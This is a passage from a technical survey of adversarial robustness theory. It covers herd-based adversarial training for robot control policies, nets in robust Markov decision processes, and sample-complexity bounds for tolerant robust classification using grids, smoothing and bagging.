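F(θ) = max over φ₁, …, φₘ in Φ of max over i of f(θ, φᵢ).

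No member of a herd can do more damage than the worst adversary in Φ, and a herd that may choose its members freely can include that adversary. A perfectly trained herd of ten thus gives the learner the same problem as a perfectly trained herd of one. Dong and colleagues also conclude that a herd helps by improving the process of optimisation, not by changing the solution it aims for. This also means that their theorem about packings does not describe the method they use, in which the adversaries move and nobody checks how far apart they are.

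The final method also changes the objective to an average over the k most damaging adversaries in the herd, instead of using only the worst. Dong and colleagues do this because optimizing for the worst case may make the policy too cautious if Φ includes conditions that could never occur. They give the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can choose physically impossible settings. RAP is the special case in which k is the size of the herd.

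With a fixed list of adversaries, the average of the k largest losses is usually lower than the largest loss. For example, if the three largest losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their average is 0.6. But if the adversaries can learn, all three can adopt the attack that causes the loss of 0.9, which raises the average to 0.9. The reasoning behind Lemma 3 also shows that, with perfect training, the average equals F(θ) for every k. Averaging therefore reduces caution only if the adversaries stay different, and the objective does not require that.

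### Experiments with a herd

Dong and colleagues tested a herd of ten adversaries, with k = 3, on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2d in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In each iteration, they measured the policy's reward against all ten adversaries and updated only the three that reduced it most. They then measured all ten again and trained the policy against the worst three.

After training, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary to minimise its reward, repeating this with ten random seeds. The table gives the normalised rewards, with their spreads, when the policies learned by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard method that limits how much the policy changes in each update:

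| Robot | No adversary | RARL | RAP | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.007 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 ± 0.26 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |

The herd did best on all three robots. If the spreads are standard deviations over ten seeds, its lead over the next best method is about three standard errors on Hopper and Walker2d and about two on Half-Cheetah. Without disturbance, the herd also led on Hopper (0.95, against 0.84 for RAP) and Half-Cheetah (0.87, against 0.77 for training with no adversary). On Walker2d it roughly equalled training with no adversary (0.84 against 0.85), while RAP scored 0.43. Under random noise in the robot's actions, which was an easier test, the herd and RARL tied on Half-Cheetah at 0.76.

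The results were less clear with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a related and widely used method. Against a new worst adversary, Hopper scored 0.65 with no adversary in training, 0.88 with RARL, 0.68 with RAP and 0.87 with the herd, so RARL's single adversary did as well as the herd's ten. Half-Cheetah scored 0.24 ± 0.04 with RARL, 0.28 ± 0.39 with RAP and 0.51 ± 0.43 with the herd. Walker2d scored 0.30 ± 0.13 with no adversary, 0.51 ± 0.16 with RARL, 0.53 ± 0.24 with RAP and 0.71 ± 0.37 with the herd. On each of these last two robots, the herd's lead over RAP is only about 1.3 standard errors.

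The difference between TRPO and PPO on Hopper suggests that the herd helps with optimisation rather than covering. Switching algorithms changes neither Φ nor the loss, so every cover stays the same size. If RARL did poorly with TRPO because one adversary is too few to cover Φ, one adversary should also have been too few with PPO. A more natural explanation is that TRPO with a single adversary tends to settle in a poor local optimum, as in the wind example, and PPO avoided it on this robot.

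An ablation on Hopper supports this. Dong and colleagues compared their method with a variant that updates all ten adversaries in every iteration instead of only the worst three. Against a new worst adversary, the variant scored 0.63 ± 0.22, compared with 0.84 ± 0.14 for the original. Both versions use ten adversaries, so the number of adversaries cannot explain the difference.

They also tested the variant's policy against the worst adversary in its own herd and were surprised that it did badly there too. Training had therefore not solved even the finite problem, possibly because ten adversaries all improving at once are harder to learn against than three. If the only problem had been that the herd failed to cover Φ, the policy would have done well against the herd and badly against adversaries outside it.

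Dong and colleagues also varied the robots' mass and friction after training at a single setting. Policies trained with the herd did clearly better than the others on Hopper and Half-Cheetah and were competitive on Walker2d. On Hopper, their performance declined gradually as mass and friction moved away from the training values, and about equally in both directions. This is evidence of useful robustness, but the adversaries pushed on the robot's body and did not control mass or friction.

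Testing the 1/ε claim would require measuring how the gap between F_S(θ) and F(θ) shrinks as the herd grows, but these experiments all use herds of ten. The newly trained adversary is also trained by gradient methods, which may miss the strongest attack, so each score is only an upper bound on the policy's true worst-case reward.

### Distributions instead of lists

Two of the herd's aims, finding the worst case and avoiding excessive caution, conflict. If the inner search misses the worst case, the policy looks better than it is, and if Φ contains implausible adversaries, the policy becomes too cautious. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* that these two errors do not cancel. Their new method looks for a worst-case distribution over adversaries instead of a single worst adversary, and trains the policy to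 maximise a lower quantile of its reward under that distribution.

This makes a difference only if the distribution is restricted. An adversary that can choose any distribution can maximise the average loss by putting all the probability on the single worst adversary. Requiring the distribution to be spread out prevents a few implausible adversaries from dominating. The lower quantile then keeps the objective focused on bad outcomes. For example, if ten equally likely outcomes have rewards of 1 to 10, the average is 5.5, but the reward that the policy exceeds 80% of the time is 2.

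The quantile limits how probable bad outcomes can be without affecting the policy. If training maximises the 10% quantile, disastrous outcomes with a total probability of 5% may have no effect. The guarantee therefore resembles that of the scenario approach, which also allows a small probability of failure, but here the adversary helps to choose the distribution. In the experiments, the new method was considerably more robust than earlier ones, and a simplified version needed less computation and was only slightly worse.

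*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) drops the adversary networks. Its method, Advis, protects a policy against changes to its inputs and estimates the worst case from the episodes that ordinary training collects. The paper reports the highest worst-case rewards among the methods it tested, and faster training than the other robust methods. It uses a large population of adversaries only for evaluation. This is safer than training against a population, because each adversary gives a valid upper bound on the policy's worst-case reward, whether or not the population covers Φ.

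### Nets of value functions and policies

Proofs about robust Markov decision processes also use nets, but usually not nets of adversaries. In such a process, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of the next state from a set around estimated values. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 state-action pairs, each with nine free probabilities, so the adversary controls 360 numbers. A list of adversaries that covered all the possible choices would be far too long to use.

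Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, ask how much data the agent needs to estimate the probabilities well enough to find a nearly optimal robust policy. They assume that the adversary's choices in different states are independent, so the worst case can be worked out one step at a time. The remaining difficulty is that the policy and its value function, which gives the agent's expected future reward from each state, depend on the same data as the estimates. To make the estimates reliable for all policies and value functions at once, they cover the set of policies and the set of value functions with nets.

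Suppose there are s states and a actions, and the total reward is at most V. The number of value functions in the smallest net of radius ε is at most

(1 + V/ε)^s,

and the number of policies is at most (1 + 4/ε)^(sa). Unlike the bound in Theorem 1 of the herd paper, these are upper bounds, which is what the argument requires. Replacing all the value functions with the net adds at most 2ε to the error of one step.

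With ten states, four actions, V = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bounds on the size of these nets are about 10^20 value functions and 3 × 10^64 policies. Nobody has to compute with the nets, because they are only used to bound the probability that the data are misleading about any member. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the net's size, which is about 46 for the value functions and 149 for the policies. A learner that trains against a list of adversaries, however, has to evaluate every member.

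If the adversary can choose independently for each combination of state and action, some deterministic policy is optimal, and there are only 4^10 of those, or about a million. The net of policies is then unnecessary. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples that Yang and colleagues need in this case grows like

s²aV⁴/(ε²ρ²),

where ρ is the size of the set of probabilities around the estimates. If the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state are linked, the best policy may have to randomise, and the net of policies is needed after all. The number of samples then gains an extra factor of a or a², depending on how the set is defined.

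The adversary's own problem is solved by duality, which replaces the search over probabilities with an easier one. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, use this in a planner that simulates many possible futures before each decision. If the adversary can move a total probability of up to ρ from some next states to others, the worst expected value is

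max over c of [c − E(max(0, c − v)) − ρ · (c − v_min)],

where v is the value of the next state under the estimated probabilities, v_min is the smallest possible value, and c is at least v_min. For example, suppose that v is 0 or 1 with equal probability and ρ = 0.1. The adversary moves a probability of 0.1 from the better state to the worse one, which lowers the expected value from 0.5 to 0.4. The formula gives the same answer at c = 1.

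The search is over a single number c, however many states there are. Dam and colleagues say that computing the worst case for each step takes on the order of s log s operations, only slightly more than computing an ordinary average. Their proof also uses a net of functions max(0, c − R), where R is the reward. If rewards are at most 1, the values c = 0.01, 0.02, …, 1 give a net of 100 functions at radius 0.01, and in general about 1/r functions suffice at radius r. A count of order 1/r is an upper bound here because c alone determines each function in the family.

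In theory, the planner's estimate of the robust value has an error of order 1/√m after m simulated futures, the same rate as in ordinary planning. Dam and colleagues tested the planner on Frozen Lake, a small game in which each move may slip in the wrong direction. When the planners assumed a 30% chance of slipping and the true chance was 10%, the best robust version reached the goal in 58% of runs, compared with 15% for the ordinary planner.

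## Classification errors: the margin a finite list needs and its cost in data

The Lr bound for a fixed net requires a loss that changes gradually with the adversary. The 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, jumps wherever a perturbation crosses the classifier's decision boundary, so no finite L exists.

For example, suppose an input is the number x = 0, its correct label is 0, and an attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Every attack lands within 0.1 of one of the eleven points −1, −0.8, …, 1. A classifier that outputs 1 between 0.45 and 0.55 and 0 everywhere else is right at all eleven points but wrong on that interval, so F_S = 0 and F = 1. A finer list has the same problem, because another classifier can err on a narrower interval between its points.

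Simple classifiers can fail in this way too. Suppose the attacker can choose any point in a disc of radius 1, and the finite list contains 100 evenly spaced points around the disc's edge. A straight line at distance 0.9997 from the centre can cut off a sliver of the disc between two neighbouring points. A linear classifier with that line as its boundary can be wrong on the sliver and right at all 100 points.

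Many classifiers output the sign of a score, and a margin in that score solves the problem. Suppose the score has Lipschitz constant L and the list is an r-cover. If the score is on the correct side of zero by more than Lr at every listed point, its sign is correct at every point the list covers. But this requires a bound on L, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. A margin in the size of the attack does not require one.

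### Tolerance

From here on, let r be the radius of the attack, and let the robust error R_r(h) be the probability that a random input x has some point within r that classifier h labels wrongly. Let H be the class of classifiers available for training, such as all networks of a given design. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, call a learner γ-tolerant if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a classifier g with

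R_r(g) ≤ min over h in H of R_(1+γ)r(h) + ε.

Here ε is an error rate. With r = 8/255 and γ = 1/8, the learner has to withstand pixel changes of 8/255 almost as well as the best classifier in H withstands changes of 9/255. The argument for this weaker goal is that nobody knows the right radius exactly, and someone who picks 8/255 would usually have accepted 9/255.

The same paper uses tolerance to analyse a popular method called perturb-and-smooth. The learner moves each training input to a random point nearby and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The learner then labels a new input by a majority vote of that classifier's labels in a small ball around the input.

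Without tolerance, this method can fail on a simple problem. Half of the data is at x = −1 with label 1, the other half is at x = 1 with label 0, and the attacker can move an input by any distance below 1. The classifiers are thresholds, which output 1 below some number t and 0 above it. The threshold t = 0 is perfectly robust, but every other threshold leaves half of the data vulnerable. For example, if t = 0.001, the attacker can move the input at 1 to 0.0005, where the classifier wrongly outputs 1.

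After random perturbation, the training data are spread over the intervals from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2. Any threshold in the gap between the two groups fits them perfectly. More data make the gap narrower, but fitting them still doesn't require a threshold of exactly 0. Smoothing doesn't change the predictions, since the majority label in an interval centred on an input is the label the threshold already gives that input.

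The method still fails on these data when tolerance is allowed. With γ = 0.1, the definition compares the learner with classifiers facing attacks of radius 1.1, which can move both inputs to the same point. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least 1/2, so the learner meets the definition even if half of its data is vulnerable.

The method works when the data have some margin. If the two inputs are moved to −1.2 and 1.2, and γ = 0.2, any threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 withstands attacks of radius 1. With 100 random perturbations of each input, the chance that the gap extends beyond this range is about 0.03%.

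In d dimensions, perturb-and-smooth needs on the order of (1 + 1/γ)^d times as much data as ordinary learning. If the vote is wrong at some point z within r of x, the trained classifier is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1+γ)r around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1+γ))^d of it. Ordinary training therefore has to reduce the error on randomly perturbed inputs to about ε times this fraction, which increases the data needed by roughly the inverse of the fraction. For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the factor is 11^10, or about 26 billion.

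### Training on a grid

A list of adversaries greatly reduces the amount of data. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, start with a grid C that comes within γr of every possible input. Their method has three steps:

1. For each training input x, list the grid points within (1+γ)r of x.
2. Find the classifier h in H that makes a mistake on the fewest lists.
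3. Give every new input the label that h gives to the nearest grid point.

Call the final classifier g. If h is right on the whole list for x, then g is right at every point within r of x. To see this, take any such point z, and let c be its nearest grid point. By the triangle inequality,

dist(x, c) ≤ dist(x, z) + dist(z, c) ≤ r + γr = (1+γ)r,

so c is on the list for x. Since h is right at c, and g gives z the same label, g is right at z.

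The robust error of g at radius r is therefore at most the probability that h errs on a list, which is at most the robust error of h at radius (1+γ)r. The argument does not require a Lipschitz constant. It also works when no classifier in H fits the data perfectly, because the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the lists makes no more mistakes there than the best classifier in H makes at radius (1+γ)r.

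The classifier that is wrong between 0.45 and 0.55 shows how the third step helps. With r = 1, γ = 0.1 and grid points at multiples of 0.2, the input 0.47 gets the label of 0.4, which is correct. The final classifier uses only the labels at grid points, so mistakes between them don't affect its predictions.

The lists must extend beyond r for the same reason. If x = 0.15, an attacker can move it to 1.15, whose nearest grid point is 1.2. That point is 1.05 from x, so a list that stopped at distance 1 would omit it.

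Ashtiani and colleagues use a grid with spacing 2γr/d, which is fine enough for any of the usual norms. Each list then has at most

k = ((1+γ)d/γ)^d

points. For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, this is 110^10, or about 2.6 × 10^20. At a millisecond per evaluation, checking the list for one training input would take 8 billion years. If the attack changes each coordinate separately, a spacing of 2γr is enough, and the list shrinks to about 11^10 points. That still takes almost ten months per input.

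### A net that appears only in the proof

In a second method from the same paper, the learner trains a classifier h robustly at radius (1+γ)r without making a list. It then labels each new input z by a majority vote of h over the ball of radius γr around z. This method trains against the worst perturbation of each input, whereas perturb-and-smooth uses a random one.

The proof uses a hitting-set net. Let

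η = 1 / (3(1 + 1/γ)^d),

which is one third of the fraction of the large ball that a small ball fills. For each x, choose a finite set of points in the large ball that meets every region of probability at least η on which some classifier in H gives a single label. Such a set exists, with a size of order V/η up to logarithmic factors, where V is the VC dimension of H.

If h is right at every point of the net for x, then the region of the large ball where h is wrong has probability below η, because otherwise the net would contain a point of that region. The region therefore fills less than a third of any small ball inside the large one. So the vote is right at every z within r of x, by a majority of more than two to one.

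For linear classifiers in ten dimensions, V = 11. With γ = 0.1, the net has on the order of 10^12 points for each input, but the learner doesn't need to locate them. The net only has to exist, because its size limits how much data training requires. The vote takes little computation, because with a majority of at least two to one, 249 random points give the right answer with probability at least 1 − 10^−6.

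The training step is harder because it requires an exact worst-case search over the large ball for each training input. In practice, this means using gradient search, which is not guaranteed to find the worst case. The grid method makes the search finite but far too long, while the smoothing method relies on whatever search procedure is available.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove this result for data that some classifier in H fits perfectly at radius (1+γ)r. For other data, their version of the method trains on the nets themselves, so the learner has to build them. A lemma in Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, makes this unnecessary. Let h\* be the best classifier at radius (1+γ)r. With enough data, and up to small sampling errors,

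- the robust error after smoothing is at most the error of h on the nets,
- that error is about the same on the training data as on new data,
- on the training data, it is at most the error of h at radius (1+γ)r, and
- this is at most the training error of h\*, because h minimises it.

The training error of h\* is close to its true error, which completes the proof. The nets again appear only in the analysis, because the proof by Raman and colleagues requires a loss between the other two to exist but does not require computing it.

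### Leaving the class

Both methods may output a classifier outside H, which Ashtiani and colleagues show is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner restricted to the class can learn tolerantly, for any γ up to a limit chosen in advance.

The construction, adapted from a 2019 paper by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, starts with n widely separated points x₁, …, x_n on a line. Each set Z containing half of these points has one classifier, which outputs 1 on a sequence of isolated points approaching each member of Z and 0 everywhere else. The sequences for different sets do not overlap, so at most one classifier outputs 1 at any point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

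A classifier is vulnerable at every point of its set Z, however small the attack, so increasing the radius from r to (1+γ)r makes no difference to any of the classifiers. Suppose the data consist of half of the points, all with label 0. The classifier whose Z is the other half is perfectly robust on them.

A learner that has seen n/4 different data points can exclude them from Z. It must then choose n/2 of the remaining 3n/4 points for Z, but n/4 of those remaining points are unseen data points. On average it picks n/6 of these, which is a third of all the data. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough for the whole class.

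Smoothing solves this problem. Isolated points have no volume, so the majority label is 0 everywhere, which is correct. The constant classifier 0 isn't in the class, but it differs from each member only at isolated points. Ashtiani and colleagues describe their learners as "almost proper" because the output is a slightly smoothed version of a classifier in H.

### Conditions that make smoothing unnecessary

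If H contains no classifiers with isolated mistakes, robust training may be enough. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) call a class regular if, for each of its classifiers, every point lies in some ball on which that classifier gives a single label. They prove that a tolerant form of robust training succeeds on regular classes and returns a classifier from the class, whatever the shape of the perturbation sets. It needs on the order of Vd/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

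Tolerance matters even for well-behaved classifiers if the perturbation sets can be arbitrary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. They construct perturbation sets for which any learner restricted to these classifiers has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though one of the classifiers is perfect. These sets are assembled from pieces of a sphere and do not resemble realistic attacks. If the perturbation sets are instead balls of a fixed radius, robust training of linear classifiers needs only about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

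Raman and colleagues impose a joint condition on the perturbations and the classifiers. Whenever a classifier errs on a perturbation in the smaller set, it must also err on a whole ball of radius s that contains this perturbation and lies in the larger set. If a list covers the larger set at radius s, some perturbation on the list is within s of the ball's centre. That perturbation lies in the ball, so the classifier errs on it too. Testing the list therefore detects every classifier that errs on the smaller set.

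Linear classifiers with ordinary balls of perturbations meet this condition. If such a classifier is wrong at z, it is also wrong throughout a ball of radius s that touches z and lies on the same side of the boundary. An error on the sliver of the disc that fell between 100 listed points becomes easy to detect once the list covers a slightly larger disc. The learner needs an amount of data of order V log N/ε², where N is the size of the cover, but again does not need the cover itself. Because the distance is between transformations, such as rotations by different angles, N can be small even for large images.

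The compression method in the 2023 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues makes no assumption about the class. It trains a sequence of classifiers, each mainly on perturbations that the earlier ones got wrong, and smooths their majority vote. The data it needs grows only in proportion to Vd log(1 + 1/γ), apart from smaller logarithmic factors. But it is much more complicated than the later methods. With 10,000 training inputs, d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the proof requires a vote among about 630 classifiers.

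Raman and colleagues also study a learner that may fail on a fraction ρ of each input's perturbations. A learner restricted to H still cannot always compete with the best classifier under the same allowance. But ordinary robust training can compete with the best classifier that withstands every perturbation, using about V/(ρ²ε²) examples up to logarithmic factors, a bound in which the dimension does not appear. As with the scenario approach, an attacker who searches may still find the perturbations on which the classifier fails.

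### The logarithm of the list

The grid method needs far less data than the length of its lists suggests. If the attacker has k perturbations of each input, the VC dimension of the robust loss is only a factor of order log k larger than V. Ashtiani and colleagues credit this lemma to a later version of *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018).

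The proof counts labellings. Take m training inputs, each with its k perturbations, which makes mk points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension V can label these points in at most (emk/V)^V ways. The labelling determines which of the m inputs suffer a robust error. For every pattern of robust errors to be possible, there must be at least 2^m labellings, so

2^m ≤ (emk/V)^V.

The left side doubles with each additional input, while the right side grows only as a power of m, so m is at most about V log₂ k, plus smaller terms.

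For the grid with d = 10 and γ = 0.1, k is about 2.6 × 10^20 but log₂ k is only about 68. With V = 11, the inequality fails once m exceeds 830, so the VC dimension of the robust loss is at most about 76 times that of the ordinary loss. The data requirement grows roughly in proportion to this factor, while the computation for each input grows by a factor of k. With the coarser grid of 11^10 points, the computation falls by a factor of 10 billion, while log₂ k only halves, to about 35.

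Attias and colleagues first studied learners that output a random mixture of classifiers, and the 2018 bound for these learners contains k log k instead of log k. For the grid above, k log k is about 10^22. The extra factor of k makes a fine cover useless even in theory, whereas log k grows only in proportion to d log(d/γ) for small γ.

Listing can be unavoidable for a learner with limited access to the attacks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider a learner that can only draw random samples from the perturbation sets. For some classes, it needs on the order of (A/γ)^d draws even with tolerance, where A is the diameter of the sets and γ is an absolute distance. The learner needs a stronger tool than sampling, such as a procedure for robust training, to benefit from the small data requirement.

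### Data requirements without the logarithm

Two papers show that even the factor log k is unnecessary. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that about V/ε examples are enough when some classifier in H is perfectly robust. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves the same result by a different method and adds a bound of order V/ε² for data that no classifier fits perfectly. Both bounds match ordinary learning up to constant factors and hold for any sets of perturbations, finite or infinite, without tolerance.

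The improvement is large. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives a bound of order 2^V/ε for the same problem, up to logarithmic factors.

Both methods are forms of bagging, in which many classifiers trained on random parts of the data vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability 1/2, train robustly on what remains, and repeat. The classifiers vote separately on each input, including perturbed ones. The exact version trains one classifier on each of the 2^m subsets of the m examples.

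Their proof concerns how often the vote fails on an example left out of training. Suppose this happens for q of the m examples, and for each of these q examples fix one perturbation zᵢ on which the vote is wrong.

At least half of the classifiers trained without example i are wrong at zᵢ. Half of all subsets omit i, so at least a quarter of all the classifiers are wrong at zᵢ. On average, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q perturbations, so at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong on q/5 or more.

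But a classifier can be wrong at zᵢ only if its subset omits example i, since robust training gets every perturbation of the retained examples right. A particular pattern of q/5 or more mistakes can therefore arise from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets. By Sauer's lemma there are at most (eq/V)^V patterns, so

1/16 ≤ (eq/V)^V · 2^(−q/5).

This is impossible for q ≥ 60V, so the vote fails on fewer than 60V of the examples. The argument does not depend on the number of perturbations, because each example contributes only one, a perturbation on which the vote fails.

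For V = 11, the proof gives an average robust error of at most 1% with about 66,000 examples. The constant 60 is close to log₂ k for the ten-dimensional grid, so the proven advantage over the grid method is small there. For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 8/255 and γ = 1/8, however, the list has about 9^3072 grid points, and log₂ k is about 9,700. If a network had a VC dimension of a million, the new bound would still give no guarantee with 60 million images.

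Montasser's method trains robust classifiers repeatedly, and the number it needs is proportional to the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the problem with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. For a class of VC dimension V, the dual VC dimension can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 4,095 when V = 11, although the two dimensions are equal for linear classifiers. Montasser also proves that some classes need this many. With fewer calls to a robust training procedure, a learner can have a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has.

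Each call must also solve the inner problem exactly for every training input, so the new methods need less data but don't make the search for attacks easier. Smoothing with tolerance needs more data but only one round of robust training. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among networks trained by gradient search would reduce robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, continued training lowers the robust loss on the training data but raises it on new data.

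### Merging perturbations that classifiers treat alike

A finite list of perturbations doesn't require a grid or a distance. If every classifier under consideration gives two perturbations the same label, the list needs only one of them. Ten straight lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so 56 perturbations are enough to test ten linear classifiers in the plane exactly, however large the set of attacks. The same list is exact for any vote among the ten, because the vote depends only on their labels.

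Applying the distance D to a finite set of classifiers and merging only perturbations at distance zero gives a list with no error, even though the loss jumps. Sauer's lemma, with inputs and classifiers exchanged, shows that the number of distinct label patterns grows no faster than a power of the number of classifiers, with the dual VC dimension as the exponent.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses this idea when the learner does not know which perturbations are possible. The learner can only submit a classifier and an example to an attacker, which either returns a perturbation that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

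The learner first trains a candidate classifier on every small subset of the data, with a subset size of order V. For each training example, it then builds a list of perturbations as follows:

1. Start with the unperturbed input.
2. Construct a test classifier that is right on a perturbation exactly when the candidates' pattern of right and wrong answers matches one already on the list.
3. Submit it to the attacker. If the attacker returns a perturbation, its pattern is new, so add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

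This resembles the exchange method, but it looks for new patterns instead of large losses. It stops because there are finitely many patterns. The learner then runs a boosting algorithm on the merged list, increasing the weight of perturbations that its classifiers get wrong, and outputs their majority vote.

The procedure is impractical because it has too many candidates to train. With 1,000 training examples and subsets of size 11, there are more than 10^25. It also requires a perfect attacker, which Montasser and colleagues note is generally intractable even for simple sets of perturbations.

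Boosting can also turn a learner that does not account for attacks into a robust one. It treats all k perturbations of every training input as separate examples. Each round reduces the vote's error rate by a constant factor. For the vote to be right on all k perturbations, this rate must fall below 1/k, which takes on the order of log k rounds.

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) proves that, in general, a reduction must call the ordinary learner on the order of log k times, even for a class of VC dimension 1. The paper's method makes on the order of (log k)² calls. For the ten-dimensional grid, that is about 68 and 4,600 calls respectively, ignoring constant factors. Perturb-and-smooth calls the ordinary learner only once, but it needs tolerance and far more data.

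### Continuous losses

For losses that vary continuously, covering numbers replace the VC dimension in determining how much training data is needed. With enough training inputs, the average worst-case loss on them is close to its value on new data for every model at once. The number of inputs needed grows with the logarithm of the size of a cover of the models' loss functions, as with the nets of policies and value functions.

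A cover of the perturbations connects the robust losses to the ordinary ones. Let S be a list of k perturbations that covers Φ at radius s, and suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L in φ. For any two models,

|F_S(θ) − F_S(θ′)| ≤ max over φ in S of |f(θ, φ) − f(θ′, φ)|,

because two maxima over the same list cannot differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding terms. If the ordinary losses of two models differ by at most ε at all mk perturbed training inputs, their worst-case losses therefore differ by at most ε + Ls on each training input. A cover of the ordinary losses on the mk perturbed inputs is also a cover of the robust losses, at a slightly larger radius.

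For many classes, including linear predictors with bounded weights, the logarithm of this cover's size grows only as log(mk). The number of perturbations again enters through log k, which is of order d log(1/s), and the learner never has to build the list. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) uses this type of argument to bound the covering number of a regularised adversarial loss by that of the ordinary loss, taking the set of perturbations into account. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) studies the same covering numbers for neural networks, where computing them is the main difficulty in extending ordinary generalisation bounds to robust training.

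If the loss is also Lipschitz in θ, the worst-case loss F is Lipschitz with the same constant, and a cover of Θ can replace the cover of Φ, as in the argument for sampling from an optimal mixture. The amount of data needed then grows with n, the number of parameters, and does not depend on d. But for a network with a million weights, n is much larger than d log(1/s) for most attacks, so bounds that use the magnitudes of the weights instead of their number can be more informative.
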